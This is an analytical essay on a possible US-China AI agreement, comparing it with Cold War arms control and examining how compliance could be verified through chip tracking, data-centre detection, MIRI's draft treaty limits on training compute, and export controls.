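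Some historians think American technology helped bring about the 1987 treaty. Reagan was planning a missile defence system, partly in space, and Soviet leaders feared they could not match it. But the same fear also made agreement harder. At Reykjavik in 1986 the two leaders came close to much deeper cuts, but the talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine the American system to the laboratory and Reagan refused. The 1987 treaty became possible after Gorbachev stopped making it depend on limits to missile defence. McGuire's plan could meet a similar obstacle, since the American lead that was supposed to persuade China to negotiate would be what Beijing most wanted to limit and Washington least wanted to give up.

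McGuire is right that a crisis came before the first agreements. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Radio Moscow to save time. The hotline agreement followed eight months later. But negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958, and people had suggested a direct line before the crisis. The crisis made leaders willing to finish work that others had started. This is a good argument for preparing an AI agreement early, as IFP recommends, even if only a disaster would persuade anyone to sign it.

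Mythos and the Hugging Face attack have perhaps played a small version of that role. They caused enough alarm for two governments to announce a channel, but not enough to hurry it along. The 1963 hotline was working ten weeks after the two sides signed. Seven weeks after the September announcement, Washington and Beijing had not publicly said who would staff theirs. (The engineers of 1963 also had an easier task, because the hotline did not need a definition of an incident.)

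The size of the American lead also mattered in the Cold War. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and that year's agreements, which included the hotline, did not limit their number. By 1972, when the superpowers first agreed to limit their long-range missiles, the Soviet Union had more land-based launchers than the United States. This suggests that rivals can agree on a hotline even when one is far ahead, but that limits on weapons are easier to agree on when the two are roughly equal. That is a reason not to widen the gap before negotiating, though one rivalry is too little evidence to settle the question.

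The comparison has serious weaknesses. The Soviet Union traded little with the United States, so it had no equivalent of China's mineral exports, and trade disputes were less likely to spill over into arms control. Governments also owned the nuclear weapons, so the leaders on the hotline could give orders to the people who controlled them, whereas an AI incident may begin in a private company that has not yet noticed it.

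The chip controls differ more deeply from CoCom in what they withhold. CoCom slowed Soviet industry, but by 1963 the Soviet Union could build its own warheads and missiles, so Moscow had something to bargain with even without Western exports. The chip controls restrict the main input to AI, the technology that Washington and Beijing would be negotiating about. Beijing can therefore see a negotiated limit on AI as the final step in keeping China behind.

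China was in a similar position in 1963. It was still working on its first nuclear weapon when the other powers banned tests in the atmosphere, and Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect their monopoly. China exploded its first bomb the following year and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

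## Could an agreement be checked, and do chip controls help?

The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were too hard to detect. An agreement on AI faces the same difficulty, since a training run in a closed building is easier to hide than an open-air bomb test. How much checking an agreement needs depends largely on what a government could gain by breaking it.

### What cheating would gain

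| Agreement | What cheating would look like | What the cheat would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Staying silent about an accident, or blaming it on hackers | Less embarrassment, and secrecy about what a model can do |
| Shared testing methods | Keeping back the best tests, or using the other side's tests to train stronger models | Some technical knowledge |
| Bans on particular uses | Secretly connecting AI to a banned weapon or attack | Speed or surprise in a crisis |
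| Limits on training | Training a bigger model than the limit allows, in a hidden data centre or disguised as ordinary use | A lead of months, perhaps more |
| A halt to dangerous development | The same, plus secret research into more efficient methods | Possibly a decisive advantage, if the other side has really stopped |

The first two need almost no inspection. If a Chinese AI agent shuts down an American hospital, Washington will know about the damage even if Beijing stays silent. A government that gets little in return for its advice on testing can stop giving it.

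Bans on particular uses are harder to check than their place in the table suggests. No outsider can see whether a missile force's software requires a human decision, and an engineer could change it minutes after an inspector left. The Peru understanding on nuclear weapons therefore depends on neither leader wanting a machine to start a nuclear war. A promise not to attack power grids with AI would be somewhat easier to check because a blackout is obvious, but the victim would still have to prove who caused it.

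Cheating pays best under limits on training or a halt. These are also the agreements where counting chips helps most.

### Following the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides checking AI chips into three parts: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and monitoring those at declared sites.

TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could record each chip when TSMC makes it and follow it through testing, packaging and shipping to the data centre that installs it. If a factory refused to let them in, the agreement could require it to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, partly because a factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

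Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. Inspectors also need to know which building a chip is in. Epoch AI located about 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

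Satellites can find the biggest sites. About 10,000 H100s draw 10 megawatts and need a row of cooling towers, which looks odd beside a fairly small building. A program that searches satellite images for data centres recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Electricity records are of limited help because cryptocurrency mines and smelters also draw a lot of power around the clock.

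These results assume that nobody is trying to hide. A government could put a data centre in a mine, give it its own power supply and pass off the construction as mining. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that an underwater site could support a training run on 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions, and that an underground site would be much easier to maintain. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be hard to conceal. Their estimates come from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

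People can reveal secret data centres that satellites miss. A large one needs engineers, suppliers and electricians, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) also suggests checking the designs of declared data centres for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear plants.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to make sure the chips stay there. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. They think governments could set this up in under two years. American and Soviet negotiators agreed to similar monitoring of missile factories.

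Inspectors must then work out what the chips are doing. Large training runs need much more traffic between chips than running a finished model for users does. Inspectors could measure this traffic, or install slower cables that allow ordinary use but make large training runs impractical. They could also rerun a sample of a company's declared work and compare the results. However, training is becoming harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of answers and the developer adjusts it to favor those that scored well, so much of the training looks like ordinary use.

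Chips could eventually do some of this checking themselves. A chip might report its location, keep a record of its work that its owner cannot alter, or stop running unless both governments renewed its licence. Current chips have some of the necessary security features, but a determined state could probably defeat them. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2024 that chips able to resist covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop.

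In 2026, governments have satellites, sales records, human inspectors, cameras and the ability to switch off a data centre. Most of the subtler methods are still being researched. By IFP's count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification for AI. IFP lists several ideas that need development. One is to use meters to infer a chip's task from its power use. Another is an AI inspector that would examine a company's secrets, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. IFP also wants a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught, or for catching others.

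Until such tools work, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. IFP warns that an agreement to slow AI development could then become an agreement to stop it.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its technical governance team wants to halt AI development, possibly for decades. The team drafted a full agreement, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The conference version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues defends the plan against objections.

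The draft limits training by the total number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer must disclose its code and data.
- Above 10^24, training is forbidden. DeepSeek used about three times this much for its V3 model of December 2024.
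- For models that already exist, further training above 10^23 is forbidden.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a declared site within 120 days. Companies could still own their chips and use them to run existing models.

The limit of 16 chips comes from a simple calculation:

time to break the limit = FLOP limit ÷ (number of chips × speed × share of that speed achieved)

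An H100 performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If a developer gets half of that in practice, 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The table applies the same formula to larger hidden sites and to a looser limit of 10^27 FLOP, which two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would use.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
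|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

A hidden site of 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites can reliably find, could exceed MIRI's limit in little more than a day but would need over three years to exceed the looser limit. Governments could therefore check a limit on the largest training runs much more easily than the halt MIRI wants.

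That advantage would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to lower a limit of 10^27 to 10^24 within about six years, or within three if efficiency improves tenfold a year, which IFP thinks possible. MIRI would therefore also ban research into more efficient training. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in organisations that might break the ban.

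The United States and China would run the agreement through a council on which each had a veto. The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access to the suspected site within 24 hours. But the council must approve every inspection unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which MIRI took as its model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes against it. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have their satellites and spies, but a government that suspected a hidden data centre might have no peaceful way to see inside it.

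If a country broke the agreement, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage its AI projects, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Members would promise not to treat such measures as provocation, but the United States would probably break that promise if China bombed a data centre on American soil.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A great power that had decided to leave would probably refuse. MIRI itself cites North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. It suggests stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

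Scher and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Neither government currently wants such an agreement, and the United States would lose its lead under it. Because the chips would still exist, a country that openly broke the rules could make fast progress before others stopped it. They also write that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips could be "quite difficult". They accept these problems because they think a race to superintelligence is more dangerous. Readers who consider extinction much less likely will find these drawbacks harder to justify.

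One of the draft's assumptions is already outdated. In August 2025 the team judged that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research, so letting companies run them seemed fairly safe. IFP reports that AI companies now give their models a growing share of that research. A data centre with permission to run a model for customers could use it to invent better training methods, and inspectors would find this much harder to detect than a training run.

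### Whether chip controls make counting easier

Export controls help inspectors by keeping most chipmaking in a few friendly countries. IFP credits the controls on chipmaking equipment with giving the United States a 50-to-100-fold advantage over China in producing computing power. If nearly all AI chips come from American designers, the Commerce Department can require those companies to record their customers, and IFP wants the department to turn the records into a registry. Licensing an H200 sale also creates a record of the sale. The Chip Security Act, a bill that IFP supports, would require AI chips to include location verification.

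These records are incomplete. IFP complains that Washington does not enforce rules meant to stop TSMC and Samsung from making AI chips for Chinese front companies. American records also give Beijing no information about chips in the United States. If China is to accept limits, it will want its own way to count American chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not work out how the two countries would check each other.

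Smuggling has the opposite effect, because companies with smuggled chips have much more reason to hide them than companies that bought theirs legally. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, enough to fill 66 sites of 10,000 each. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary commercial use, and Beijing could order their owners to declare them. But the owners would be admitting that they had obtained the chips in violation of US export law, so Washington would probably have to offer an amnesty.

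A separate Chinese chip industry would also make counting harder, because Washington would depend on access to factories inside China. The factories are too big to hide, but their output is harder to verify. If only 26 per cent of SMIC's most advanced chips work, as CNAS estimated, a dishonest manager could report working chips as scrap. MIRI's draft partly deals with this by counting broken chips as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

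The November 2026 rule on rented chips may also make Chinese companies harder to monitor. When they rent chips in a Malaysian data centre, a foreign operator can show inspectors its customer records and cut a customer off. If the rule leads Chinese companies to use smuggled or Chinese-made chips instead, American officials will know less about what those companies are doing. But if the companies simply end up with fewer chips, there will be less to monitor.

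Nobody has measured whether export controls do more to help verification or to hinder it. IFP argues that tighter controls and better verification support each other, but it is campaigning for both. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which is a more useful test than China's total supply. By that test, the chip controls have probably made verification harder so far, because they created the market for smuggled chips. The controls on chipmaking equipment have probably made it easier by keeping China's own production small. Whether they will still do so in 2030 depends on how much they speed up Chinese chipmaking, which is still disputed.

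An agreement could change the controls. Under MIRI's draft, members could normally sell AI chips to one another as long as inspectors tracked them, so most American restrictions on selling chips to China would end. Chinese companies could buy chips openly and would have less reason to smuggle them. Sales of equipment for making AI chips would need the council's unanimous approval, so Washington could keep blocking them. This arrangement resembles Mallaby's trade of looser controls for safety commitments, with inspections added.

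### What inspectors might learn

Chip controls would achieve less if inspections gave China the knowledge the controls are meant to withhold. An inspector who counts racks in a data centre learns how much computing power a company has, but not how to make the chips. An inspector who reads the company's training code learns much more. MIRI's draft would let Chinese inspectors examine the code and data for some American training runs, and let American inspectors do the same in China. The United States would have more to lose because its companies are ahead.

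Although the draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices, they could still remember a clever method. This would matter less while large training runs were banned, but if the agreement collapsed, China could use what its inspectors had learned.

Some checks, such as monitoring a data centre's gates or power supply, reveal much less because nobody has to read code. MIRI would also allow more automated methods at military sites. But each government would worry that the other's monitoring devices contained spying equipment. A switch that lets Beijing disable American chips would be an even greater risk, because hackers might learn to use it.

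Governments therefore have to give up some secrecy to be more certain that an agreement is being kept. With today's tools, they can check where large numbers of chips are while protecting most secrets, but they would have to reveal much more to prove what the chips are doing.

### The record of China and the United States

McGuire, who was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Trump's first term, thinks that any AI agreement with China would be "impossible to verify" and that Beijing probably would not keep it. He says China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments, though he gives no examples in the article.

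His first claim is too broad. Incident notices need little verification, and intelligence agencies can already find most large data centres. Paul Nitze, one of Ronald Reagan's arms control advisers, argued that verification is good enough if it reveals any militarily significant cheating in time to respond. A limit of 10^27 FLOP might meet that standard for now, since a hidden site of 10,000 H100s would take years to exceed it. MIRI's limit would not meet the standard, because the same site could exceed it before inspectors arrived.

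McGuire's own plan also depends on detection, since he expects superior American models to catch any Chinese cheating. If they can, better technology can solve the verification problem, and work on it can proceed before the United States has a longer lead.

There is evidence for his second claim. China joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1992, and a few years later a Chinese state company sold Pakistan magnets for centrifuges that enrich uranium. In 1993 Washington imposed sanctions over missile technology that China had sent to Pakistan after promising to follow international limits on such exports. American officials also question whether China fully complies with the bans on chemical and biological weapons, but these accusations come from a rival government and outsiders have not been able to confirm them.

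In other areas China has done better. It has announced no nuclear test since 1996, although the United States suspects it of conducting very small ones. Neither country has ratified the treaty that bans nuclear tests. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times.

Beijing has reasons to doubt Washington too. The United States missed its final deadline for destroying its chemical weapons by 11 years, finishing in 2023. A 1998 American law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds, and MIRI's draft would give both countries the same power. In 2001 Washington rejected a plan to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran, which China had also signed, while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. A country that had given up its AI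 projects in return for American restraint would be badly exposed whether Washington cheated on the agreement or left it openly.

Cold War experience suggests that inspections matter at least as much as a government's character. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme in breach of a treaty that had no inspections. But it destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under the 1987 treaty, which allowed inspections for 13 years. Washington later accused Russia of breaking that treaty, but Russia tested the missile in question after the inspections had ended.

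China's known violations also mostly involved export promises that nobody inspected. China has never accepted an inspected limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, so we can infer little from its record about how it would behave under an inspected limit on AI.
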